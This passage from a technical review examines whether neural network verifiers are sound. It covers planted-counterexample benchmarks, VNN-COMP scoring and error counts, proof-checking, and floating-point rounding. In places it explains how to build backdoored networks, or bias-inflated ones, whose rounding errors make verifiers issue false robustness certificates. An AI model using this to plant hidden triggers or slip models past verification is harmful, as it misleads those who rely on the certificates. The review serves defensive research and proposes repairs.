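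Zhou and colleagues needed two adjustments to make this work. The usual loss for classifiers keeps widening the wrong class's lead at a planted point, which makes the point easy for an attack to find, so they replaced it with a loss that stops once the lead reaches 0.01. They also trained on the attack's results from the latest 300 passes through the data instead of only the newest ones, because a network that learned to resist a new attack often lost its resistance to an old one. In tests on one architecture, an average of 0 to 1.2 out of ten counterexamples stayed hidden without the new loss, compared with 5.8 to 10 with it. None stayed hidden when the network trained on results from only the latest pass or the latest ten passes.

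After training, they attacked every ball again with a stronger PGD (1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each) and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. They discarded any problem on which an attack succeeded. Of 260 planted points in 26 networks, 206 remained. In two networks they examined, the planted points lay on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from an input that the network classifies correctly, which helps to explain why attacks miss them.

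The networks cover nine architectures, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activation functions. Zhou and colleagues kept the networks small, with at most 75 input values, because a verifier that times out on a large network gives no verdict that could reveal a bug.

### What the planted counterexamples exposed

Zhou and colleagues tested five verifiers: α,β-CROWN (which builds on the method of Wang and colleagues), NeuralSAT, PyRAT, and the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou. Each had 100 seconds per problem, and three produced false proofs.

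α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on two of the four networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small block of an image with its average. These two networks have ten hidden counterexamples between them. When the tools split neurons, each declared all ten problems verified. When they split the input region instead, α,β-CROWN declared seven verified and NeuralSAT four. Marabou's 2023 version made 29 false claims out of a possible 30 on a network with tanh and two vision transformers.

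The failures on average pooling came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both verifiers use to compute bounds. A pooling layer has a block size and a stride, the distance between one block and the next. The library handled only the case where the two are equal, and otherwise computed bounds for a different layer without warning. Its developers fixed the error using the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspected that its failures came from how it interacts with the quadratic programming part of Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the exact cause remains unknown. The 2024 version produced no false proofs on the tanh network and does not support the transformers.

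The shared library also weakens the usual safeguard of comparing different tools' answers. Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, agreed on a false result for the pooling networks. Disagreement on the problems without planted counterexamples was a better warning. On the pooling networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT verified at least 70% of these problems, while PyRAT and Marabou verified none. On the transformers, Marabou's 2023 version verified all of them, while no other tool verified any.

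Passing SoundnessBench is weaker evidence than failing it, because a faulty verifier issues a false proof only if its error is large enough to hide the counterexample before time runs out. Zhou and colleagues tested this by inserting errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on four convolutional networks. They first shrank the computed ranges and the input ball. No false proof appeared until the ranges had shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network. A bug that made every range 20% too narrow would have gone unnoticed on these networks, although it could produce false certificates elsewhere.

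They also made the verifiers discard a random share of the subproblems in branch and bound. This error showed up on the benchmark only when the share reached 38% to 45%, probably because each split turns one subproblem into two, so the search keeps growing unless the verifier discards nearly half of them. A verifier that discards 10% of its subproblems would therefore tend to time out on these hard problems, but on an easier problem it could finish and issue a false proof.

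Verifiers can also be tested without a counterexample. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value the network computes lies within the range the verifier derived for it. A value outside its range proves that the bound is wrong, even if the network's answer never changes. This test could catch smaller errors than SoundnessBench can, but only if a sample falls where the bound fails.

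### Rules and results of the verification competition

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring. A tool earns 10 points for correctly proving or refuting a property, gets none for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 for an incorrect answer.

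The organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. If the property fails on that input, every tool that answered "verified" is wrong. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, every tool that answered "verified" earns points.

Some claims therefore go untested. On a 2025 benchmark built from an object detection network, the verifier NNV took first place by reporting 71 of 72 properties as verified, ten more than α,β-CROWN, which won the competition overall. No tool found a counterexample, and the competition had no way to test the ten extra results. NNV's claims may be correct, but one of the methods its developers entered gives only probabilistic guarantees.

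In 2025 the organisers also found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They published two sets of scores. One accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property with no tolerance when they rerun it, and the other allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The rules changed again for 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table gives the number of incorrect results for each tool in the regular track, the main group of benchmarks. A dash means the tool did not compete that year.

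| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| Vibecheck, Bright, n2v | – | – | 0 |

These counts combine wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples. Only a wrong "verified" verdict is a false certificate. A tool that reports a violation without a valid counterexample may still be right that the violation exists.

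For 2025, comparing the two sets of scores separates most of the incorrect results by kind. SobolBox had 1,122 accepted "verified" answers under exact checking and 740 with the tolerance. This drop of 382 equals the rise in its incorrect results from 55 to 437, so at least 382 of the 437 were "verified" answers that a counterexample contradicted. The other 55 could be of either kind. The drop in accepted "verified" answers also equals the rise in incorrect results for CORA, NNV, NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

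SobolBox's errors came from its method rather than a programming fault. It samples points in the ball, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports "verified" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Most of the errors came from a benchmark of 1,080 sentence classification problems. α,β-CROWN solved all of them, finding counterexamples to 647 properties and verifying the other 433. The exact scoring accepted 795 "verified" answers from SobolBox, so at least 362 of these must be false if α,β-CROWN was right.

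NNV's 19 errors arose in a similar way on 200 problems from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. NNV declared 190 of the problems verified, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19. NNV lost no points and won the benchmark under exact checking, but came last when the tolerance was applied. The conflict was visible only because the benchmark's designers had kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark that Marabou had appeared to solve in 2023 had removed nearly all such images.

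Results on a 2025 version of SoundnessBench depended heavily on the scoring rule. The benchmark had 50 problems on one network, all with counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and declared 12 problems verified, while CORA found none and declared 18 verified. All 30 verified answers were false by construction, yet under exact checking the organisers gave them full points. With the tolerance, the total number of incorrect results rose by 12 for NeuralSAT and 18 for CORA. Exact checking probably missed the false answers because the counterexamples lay so close to the decision boundary that they no longer strictly violated the property when the organisers reran them.

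The organisers tightened the check in 2026 because a tolerance can make a true property count as false. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the allowed inputs. If it also violates the property exactly in a fixed reference environment, tools that answered "verified" lose points. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still earns full points, but no tool is penalised. This protects verifiers that correctly proved a property with a very small margin, but it also spares those that issued a false proof when the only known counterexample depends on the tolerance.

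The 2026 SoundnessBench has 60 problems on two networks, and its description no longer states that all of them have counterexamples. Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV had no incorrect results on any regular benchmark, and α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each, so none of these five tools can have received more than one penalty on SoundnessBench. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results overall, too many to limit its possible penalties on a 60-problem benchmark. The result looks like a large improvement for CORA, which made 18 false claims on the 2025 version. However, SoundnessBench places its counterexamples close to the boundary, so the new rule may have left some false proofs unpenalised.

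Agate's 955 errors provide little evidence about false proofs, because its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The organisers accepted none of them. On aircraft collision avoidance networks, Agate received 46 penalties where other tools found 47 counterexamples, which suggests that its verdicts there were mostly right. On an image generation benchmark, however, it received 18 penalties where others found only 12 counterexamples, so some of its reported violations were probably false alarms.

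Vibecheck came second in 2026 with no incorrect results on the regular track. Its two developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The lack of incorrect results is encouraging for code written so quickly, but it means only that no accepted counterexample contradicted any of the 1,947 properties Vibecheck declared verified.

Benchmarks that mix properties known to hold with properties known to fail provide a stricter test. Edoardo Manino built one called SAT ReLU by generating 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, and turning each into a network that reaches a certain output only if the formula has a solution. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly in 2025. But NeuralSAT and CORA also issued false proofs on SoundnessBench that year, so success on SAT ReLU does not show that a verifier is sound in general.

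### Verifiers that output a proof

Testing a verifier can find bugs but cannot show that a particular "verified" result is correct. A proof-producing verifier records its proof in a form that a separate, much simpler program can check, so the user needs to trust the checker but not the verifier.

In the small network described earlier, the output h1 − h2 has to stay above −0.05. The verifier splits both neurons on their shared input z, which gives four cases. In one of them, z ≤ 0 for the first neuron, so h1 = 0, and z ≥ 0 for the second, so h2 = z. The output is then −z, so a counterexample would need −z ≤ −0.05, or z ≥ 0.05. The first neuron's condition, z ≤ 0, can be written as −z ≥ 0, and adding these two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 0.05, which is impossible. The proof for this case is just the pair of multipliers (1, 1), which means the checker adds each inequality once.

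Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. A complete proof consists of the tree of splits and one list of multipliers for each final case. The checker confirms that each split covers both signs of z, then multiplies and adds the inequalities in each final case and checks that the result is a contradiction. It needs no search, so its code can be short.

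Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz introduced this method for Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Marabou solves its linear problems with the simplex method, whose calculations already contain the multipliers, so recording them takes little extra work. They reported that the verifier almost always produced proofs in tests on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with little overhead. But a proof needs multipliers for every final case, so its size and checking time grow with the number of splits.

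The checker can also contain errors. The original version was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues (2025) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, using exact arithmetic, and proved that it accepts only valid proofs. Users still have to trust Imandra, just as users of Tobler and colleagues' certifier have to trust Dafny.

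They also have to trust that the checker has read the right network and the right property. This is a concern because the competition's original format for properties had no precise grammar. Ladner and colleagues report that each team wrote its own program to read the files and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. A version released in 2026 has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made parsers. Even if the checker reads both files correctly, a proof about the network as a mathematical function does not cover the rounding in a deployed copy.

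Proofs of this kind suit networks whose layers are linear or piecewise linear, because every final case must reduce to linear inequalities. Average pooling is linear, so a checker that read the layer correctly could have rejected the false proofs caused by auto_LiRPA. Tanh and the attention layers of transformers are not piecewise linear, and all of Marabou's false claims on SoundnessBench involved networks of these types.

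Network size is another limit. The collision avoidance networks have 300 neurons and five inputs, while the largest image classifier in VNN-COMP has 138 million parameters. The fastest verifiers propagate bounds on graphics cards instead of using the simplex method, so they do not produce the multipliers as a by-product. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof production was tied to a specific verifier and could not be used to test most others.

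Recent work tries to remove these limits. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer proposed a proof format that different verifiers can share, based on the tree of splits. For large networks, Elboher and colleagues (2025) prove the property for a smaller, simplified network and separately prove that the simplification is valid. VNN-COMP's organisers have a long-term goal of requiring proofs for "verified" answers, but the 2026 competition still accepted such answers without them.

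## Rounding errors that invalidate certificates

Even a proof checked by a separate program usually describes a network that computes with exact real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number as a sign, a power of two and a fixed number of binary digits (24 in single precision, 53 in double precision and 11 in half precision). The computer rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number the format can hold. In single precision, this changes the result by at most one part in 2^24, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, unless the result is extremely small or too large for the format.

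A sum of several terms can lose far more precision, because the error depends on the size of the intermediate values, not the final result. Single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a program that adds 0.3 to 1,000,000 and then subtracts 1,000,000 gets 0.3125, an error of 4%. An attacker who chooses a network's weights can create such sums.

Rounding can make a certificate false if it occurs in the verifier's computation or in the network's execution. GloRo's verification code, for example, rounded a Lipschitz constant to 0. Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not account for rounding in the network.

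### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed networks whose answer depends on the order in which a program adds three numbers. Their target was MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The simplest of these networks takes one input x between 0 and 1 and contains a neuron that computes

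C = ReLU(ω·B − ω + 1),

where ω is 2^54 or more. B is the output of an earlier neuron, which equals 1 as long as x is at most 0.5 and then falls. In exact arithmetic, C is therefore 1 up to x = 0.5 and drops to 0 almost immediately afterwards, because ω magnifies even a tiny fall in B. The network answers with one class where C is 1 and with the other where C is 0.

When the network runs, it adds the 1 last, after the two large terms cancel, and gets the right value. A solver that adds 1 to ω first loses the 1 to rounding, because double precision cannot represent 2^54 + 1. It computes C = 0 everywhere, so the network appears to give the same answer for every input. Users of commercial solvers cannot easily control or even see the order of these additions.

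Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether any input in the range gets a different answer from the network than x = 0.75 does. They tried 500 values of another weight with each of 17 values of ω, and ran MIPVerify with three different solvers. MIPVerify always reported that there was no such input, although there was one in every case.

Anyone who inspected this network would notice a weight of 2^54, so the team spread ω over a chain of 20 or 50 extra layers. With 50 layers, a typical weight is only about 2.1, but the product along the chain is still 2^54. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for every such network with ω above 2^54. At exactly 2^54, all three solvers failed together on at least 92% of the networks.

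They then used the construction as a switch for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen pattern in the input. They took a robustly trained classifier of handwritten digits and added a switch that turns on when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05. While the switch is on, the network outputs the next digit, for example 4 instead of 3. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.1 can always turn it on, so no correctly classified image is robust. MIPVerify nevertheless certified 95.62% of the test images as robust, and all of those certificates were false. It reported adversarial examples for the other 4.38%, the same figure that Tjeng and colleagues had published for the network without the backdoor.

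An ordinary attack, PGD, would have exposed the false certificates. It succeeded on more than 30% of the images, so the certified accuracy was well above the empirical robust accuracy, which is impossible if the certificates are true. But when Zombori and colleagues made the trigger a pattern of nine pixels in the corner, PGD's success rate fell below 3%, the same as on the original network. The success rate of a second attack fell from 90% to the same level.

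Preliminary tests on other verifiers gave mixed results. On the network with the backdoor, nnenum declared 180 of 980 images safe, and RefinePoly, which combines bound propagation with a mixed-integer solver, declared 33 safe. Neurify processed 1,000 images and declared them all safe, but some of its bounds were infinite or undefined, which suggests that it also had an unrelated fault. ReluVal could process only the one-input network and answered correctly there.

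As a defence, Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. The digit classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The two terms with ω no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder is typically in the millions, so a lost 1 no longer matters. About half the time the remainder is negative and the backdoor never turns on. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but the verifier can now detect it. On one such network, MIPVerify exposed the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. The defence protects only against networks that rely on an exact cancellation, and Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

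### False certificates for unaltered networks

An attacker who cannot change the weights can look for inputs that the verifier only barely certifies as robust. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this with MIPVerify and two robustly trained networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. A complete verifier makes this search easy because, apart from rounding errors, it certifies every robust input, including those that are barely robust.

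The search first darkens a test image until MIPVerify certifies it but would reject a version darker by a factor of less than 10⁻⁷. It then finds the weakest point in the ball around the darkened image by requiring a slightly larger margin, which makes MIPVerify return a counterexample. Finally, it adds random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of this point. These changes barely affect the exact margin, but they alter the rounding, which makes the computed margin fluctuate. The search keeps the changes that lower the computed margin and, after 1,000 rounds, checks whether the network gives a different answer.

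Jia and Rinard tried 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five common ways of computing the networks' convolutions, 320 cases in all. They found an adversarial example in 82 cases, 16 for MNIST and 66 for CIFAR-10. Winograd convolution, the fastest of the five methods, has the largest rounding errors and accounted for 32 of the 82. In many of the cases where they found no adversarial example, the solver ran out of time before locating the boundary closely enough.

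These results show that MIPVerify is unsound for networks as they actually run, and that an attacker who supplies the inputs can find the failures. They can't be used to estimate how many published certificates are false, because every false certificate was for a darkened image that the search had placed at the edge of what MIPVerify would certify. The original test images are usually much further from that edge.

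An incomplete verifier's loose bounds give it some protection against rounding errors. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, since its lower bound on the margin had already fallen below zero. Jia and Rinard could still get a false certificate from it by constructing a network in which every ReLU before a certain neuron is always active. The neuron's input is then a linear function of the image, and CROWN's bound on it has no slack. They set the neuron's bias so that this input has a maximum of exactly zero over the ball. The neuron's output is the score of one class, and the other class has a constant score of 10⁻⁷, so in exact arithmetic the second class always wins. In all five implementations, rounding lifted the neuron's output above 10⁻⁷ for some input in the ball and changed the predicted class. Multiplying both scores by 10⁷ at the end makes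 them look ordinary.

### Certified radii that round upwards

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked ordinary models at ordinary inputs by exploiting errors in the certified radius itself. The clearest case is a linear classifier, which answers according to the sign of w·x + b. Its exact distance to the decision boundary is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

If the computed radius exceeds R, even in the last digit, the certified ball extends past the boundary, and adversarial examples may lie in the gap between the boundary and the edge of the ball. The gap can be as narrow as 10⁻¹³, and standard attacks do not find it. Trying every number is also impossible, because even the interval from 10 to 10 + 2⁻³² contains about 131,000 double-precision numbers for a single coordinate.

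The attack therefore moves the computed radius along the shortest path to the boundary, then tests random floating-point neighbours of the point it reaches. In a ReLU network, the direction of the shortest path changes from one region to the next, so the attack moves in small steps and recalculates the direction after each one, treating the network as linear within the current region.

Rounding can also make the computed length of the attacker's change too small, so Jin and colleagues use two threat models. In the weak model, an attack succeeds if the length, computed with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, is no greater than the certified radius. In the strong model, the program computes an interval certain to contain the true length, and its upper end must be no greater than the radius. Only a success in the strong model proves that the certificate is false. An attack may succeed in the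 weak model because the length was rounded down, even though the radius is correct, but a system that checks lengths with standard software would still accept the altered input.

In the weak model, the attack succeeded on more than 50% of inputs for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear support vector machine on MNIST, and up to 15% for a neural network on MNIST. Success rates in the strong model were lower but above zero. For the neural network, Jin and colleagues used the verifier of Wang and colleagues, which accepts or rejects a radius that the user proposes. With such verifiers, the attack first finds the smallest input change it can that alters the classification, then uses that change to choose the radius. The 15% therefore applies to radii next to the decision boundary, and the rate at a fixed radius such as 0.1 could be far lower.

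The 2022 version of the work also covered randomized smoothing, and according to *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, it indicated that false certificates exist for smoothed classifiers. The abstract of the 2024 version gives attack success rates only for linear classifiers and neural networks. A successful attack on a smoothed classifier is harder to interpret, because the classifier's certificates have a small chance of being wrong even without rounding errors.

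### When the certifier itself does not round

Tobler and colleagues' certifier computes with exact fractions, so only rounding in the network's execution can invalidate its certificates. Because it is a Lipschitz certifier, it overestimates how fast the margin can fall, and so fails to certify many inputs that are robust. This overestimate could in principle have been large enough to offset the network's rounding errors. Murray tested this on the three single-precision networks that Tobler and colleagues had used to evaluate their certifier.

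The first search was for any counterexample. It started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary with a standard attack, and then repeatedly halved the distance back towards the image. This produced two points on opposite sides of the boundary. The certifier certified one of them at a radius that reached the other. Murray stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each network and rechecked them all in exact arithmetic. The radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The slack does not help at distances this small, because it shrinks in proportion to the radius while the rounding error does not.

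The radii ranged from 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision and from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ in half precision. The largest half-precision radius is only about 16 times smaller than 0.141, the radius at which Tobler and colleagues certified their CIFAR-10 network.

Murray then used PGD to search for failures that would matter to a user. For every test image certified at the network's standard radius (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10), PGD looked for another valid 8-bit image within that radius that the network classifies differently. It found none for any of the three networks. An attack can miss counterexamples, but this result is believable because rounding errors in naturally trained single-precision networks are tiny. A false certificate at these radii would require errors larger than the slack in the check and the input's spare margin combined.

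This protection disappears if an attacker can edit the network. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and gave the output layer biases that cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic the scores hardly change, and biases don't affect Lipschitz constants, so the certifier treats the network as before. In single precision, however, each of these hidden values is now near a million, where neighbouring numbers are a sixteenth apart, and the output layer's sums add rounding errors proportional to these large values. The output biases cancel the added million but not the errors, which were about a million times larger than in the original network.

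The altered network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, PGD found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. PGD also refuted 204 certificates (2.5% of those issued) on Fashion MNIST, with biases of three million, and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10, with biases of four million. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in each case. The true numbers of false certificates may be higher because PGD can miss counterexamples.

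These results suggest that rounding is not a practical source of false certificates, at the radii that papers report, for someone who trains a network and runs it in single precision. It is a serious risk for someone who certifies a network from an untrusted source, because neither the accuracy nor the certified accuracy reveals that the network was altered. Biases of a million are conspicuous, but Zombori and colleagues disguised much larger weights.

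### Why a smaller radius is not a repair

Jia and Rinard warn that certifying a slightly smaller radius than the program computed, such as 0.09999 after a proof for 0.1, gives no guarantee, because the gap between the claimed and the true radius can be much larger for some networks. Jin and colleagues found errors from 10⁻¹³ up to 1,000, depending on the model, the number of features and the number of operations. In some cases, their attack still worked after they subtracted 0.1 from the certified radius.

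Raising the Lipschitz constant does not help either. Rounding can change a floating-point network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network has no useful Lipschitz constant. If inputs 10⁻⁷ apart give scores that differ by 0.0625, the rate of change between them is 625,000. A constant large enough to cover such jumps would reduce the certified radius to almost zero.

A sound repair requires calculating how large the errors can be. For errors in the certifier's own computation, Jin and colleagues propose rounded interval arithmetic, which encloses each quantity between two floating-point numbers, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up after every operation. For the linear classifier, the program divides the lowest possible value of |w·x + b| by the highest possible value of ‖w‖ and rounds down, so the radius it returns cannot exceed the true one. The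 verifier PyRAT also uses rounded interval arithmetic.

Murray's counterexamples show that a radius can be correct for the exact network but false for the network as it runs. To cover the running network too, the verifier must include the rounding of every operation, for every input in the ball. ERAN, a collection of verifiers from ETH Zürich, includes a bound propagation method, DeepPoly, that does this. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* cites it as evidence that the problem is not fundamental for deterministic verifiers. Zombori and colleagues' 33 false results came from DeepPoly combined with a mixed-integer solver, so they do not show an error in DeepPoly's own bounds.

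Complete verifiers are harder to repair. Jia and Rinard considered using a solver that works with exact fractions, but it would probably be too slow, and the verifier would also have to compute the solver's input exactly. The verifier's answers would then hold only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of provides. They see more promise in restricting every weight to multiples of one step size and every activation to multiples of another, so that each exact result is a multiple of the product of the two step sizes. Rounding to the nearest multiple then restores the exact result, as long as this product is more than twice the largest possible rounding error.

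Some verifiers model the floating-point execution precisely but handle only small networks. Murray reports that one based on mixed-integer programming was evaluated on images of 7 by 7 pixels. Another approach translates the network into C code and gives it to general software verifiers, which solved only a few problems from a benchmark whose largest network has 170,000 parameters.

### A separate allowance for the network's rounding

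Murray's own repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and subtracts an allowance for rounding from the margin. Let m be the margin that the network computes at input x. The certifier issues a certificate only if, for every competing class,

m − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the difference between the computed and exact margins at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input x′ in the ball. The exact margin at x is therefore at least m − E₁. The exact margin at x′ is lower by at most L·ε, and the computed margin at x′ is lower again by at most E₂. If m − E₁ − L·ε − E₂ is positive, the network as it runs gives the same answer at x′ as at x.

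With a margin of 2 and L = 4, exact arithmetic allows a radius of 0.5. If E₁ and E₂ are both 0.1, the radius must be below 1.8/4 = 0.45. If they are both 1 or more, the certifier cannot certify the input at any radius.

To find E₁ and E₂, the certifier follows the error through the network. Let D be the largest possible error in a layer's input, measured in the l2 norm, and r the largest possible length of the exact input. For a ReLU layer with n inputs, weight matrix W and no bias, the error in the output is at most about

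‖W‖·D + (n + 1)·u·‖ |W| ‖·r.

Here u is the relative rounding error of one operation, 2⁻²⁴ in single precision, and |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The formula omits some much smaller terms, which the certifier includes. The first part is the error from earlier layers, multiplied by at most the spectral norm. The rest is new error, which grows with the number of terms in each sum and the size of the numbers. The limit holds for any order of summation. Before using it, the certifier checks that no input in the ball can produce a value too large for the format.

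The formula explains why the altered networks no longer pass. In the MNIST network, the last hidden layer has 128 neurons, each with a bias of a million, so r is at least 1,000,000 × √128, or about 11 million. In single precision, (n + 1)·u is about 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ for this layer, so the new error in the margin may be as large as 87 times the combined size of the weights behind the two scores. Murray's certifier rejected all 598 of the refuted certificates and issued no certificates at the standard radii for any image on the three altered networks. It also rejected the tiny-radius counterexamples in all three formats.

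These worst-case bounds on rounding error compound from layer to layer and can be far above the actual error. A user who certifies a network before deploying it can tighten them by running the same weights in double precision. The error at x is at most the difference between the single- and double-precision results there, plus a tiny allowance for double-precision rounding. The same run also gives the actual size of the values inside the network, which reduces the allowance needed for the rest of the ball.

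The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for Murray's method and for GPUPoly, ERAN's version of DeepPoly for graphics cards. Figures under "Exact" ignore rounding in the network, and the other columns are for single precision. HIGGS is a dataset of particle collisions. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters, with 62 classes in the ByClass version and 47 in the Balanced version.

| Network | Murray, exact | Murray, worst case | Murray, measured | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, single |
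|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 | – | – |
| EMNIST ByClass | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

With measurements, Murray's method loses less than 1.5 percentage points on every network except CIFAR-10, where it loses 8.4. The ByClass network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 one, so size does not explain the difference. The rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, and a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as the radius Murray certifies, compared with 35 times for ByClass. On CIFAR-10, the average allowance for rounding is slightly larger than the average L·ε, so rounding takes up more of the margin than the attacker's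 change does.

GPUPoly loses much more, because it adds an allowance to every product in its analysis and these allowances build up through the layers. Even so, the table overstates how well it performs. In its original single-precision mode, GPUPoly certified 90.46% on MNIST and at most 0.02% on the other four networks, so Murray modified it to analyse the network in double precision and count only part of the single-precision rounding. This makes it more lenient than a sound verifier could be. GPUPoly's task was also easier, because it works with the l∞ norm and Murray chose a radius for which its ball fits inside the l2 ball.

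The developer of one of the two methods made the comparison, and all five networks were trained in ways designed for Lipschitz certificates, which favours Murray's absolute figures. This matters less for the share that each method loses to rounding, which differs greatly between the methods on every network except MNIST. Murray's certifier was also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics card. These times exclude computing the spectral norms, which takes up to a minute and a half for each image network.

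Neither method can yet certify networks of this size in half precision. For a layer with 784 inputs, the factor (n + 1)·u is about 0.38 in that format, compared with 0.00005 in single precision, and the error limits soon exceed any margin. In half precision, Murray's certifier rejects the CIFAR-10 network and certifies no inputs for the other networks. The modified GPUPoly also verifies none. Murray's theory assumes that sums stay in half precision. Many accelerators multiply half-precision numbers but add the products in single precision, and an analysis of that arithmetic might give useful certificates.

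In double precision, by contrast, both tools kept every certificate that they issued for the exact network. Users who can run a network in double precision can have a guarantee that includes rounding without losing certified accuracy. They still need the check if the weights come from someone else, because an attacker can choose biases large enough to make certificates false even in double precision. Murray's check would reject those certificates because its allowance for rounding grows with the biases.

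## Certified on one system, run on another

Murray's allowance covers rounding for a network that runs in one stated number format. But people often certify a network on one computer and run it on another, where the same weights can give different scores. One reason is that the two computers may use different number formats. Just above 2^24, for example, single precision can represent only every second whole number, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision.

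The order of operations matters too, because floating-point addition is not associative. Adding the 1 last gives the right answer even in single precision. Each layer of a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, in an order that depends on the hardware and the libraries. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) filled a 100-by-100 matrix with 0.01 and summed the squares of its entries on two Nvidia graphics cards. The exact answer is 1, but an A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905, because the two cards group the terms differently.

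Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, measured how common such differences are. They ran trained image classifiers on 75 systems, 64 with ordinary processors and 11 with graphics cards. For a single model and input, they got up to 26 different lists of scores. On ordinary processors, the scores depended on how many numbers the processor handles in one instruction and how many cores share the work, but repeated runs on the same system always gave the same scores.

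On graphics cards, 39 of 99 outputs varied from run to run. The software, TensorFlow, times several convolution algorithms before the first run and picks the fastest for each layer, so a brief delay elsewhere in the machine can change which one it picks. One card produced four different outputs in 33 runs.

The batch size (the number of inputs processed together) and the linear algebra library can also change the order of operations. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) showed how to amplify the small differences between libraries such as Intel's MKL and Apple's Accelerate.

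### A bound on the exact output is not enough

Szász and colleagues treat a deployed network as a function that may have several possible outputs for the same input, one for each order of operations its environment allows. A certificate for the deployed network has to cover all of these outputs. Verifiers usually bound the exact output instead, and those bounds can miss some of the possible outputs even for a sum of three numbers.

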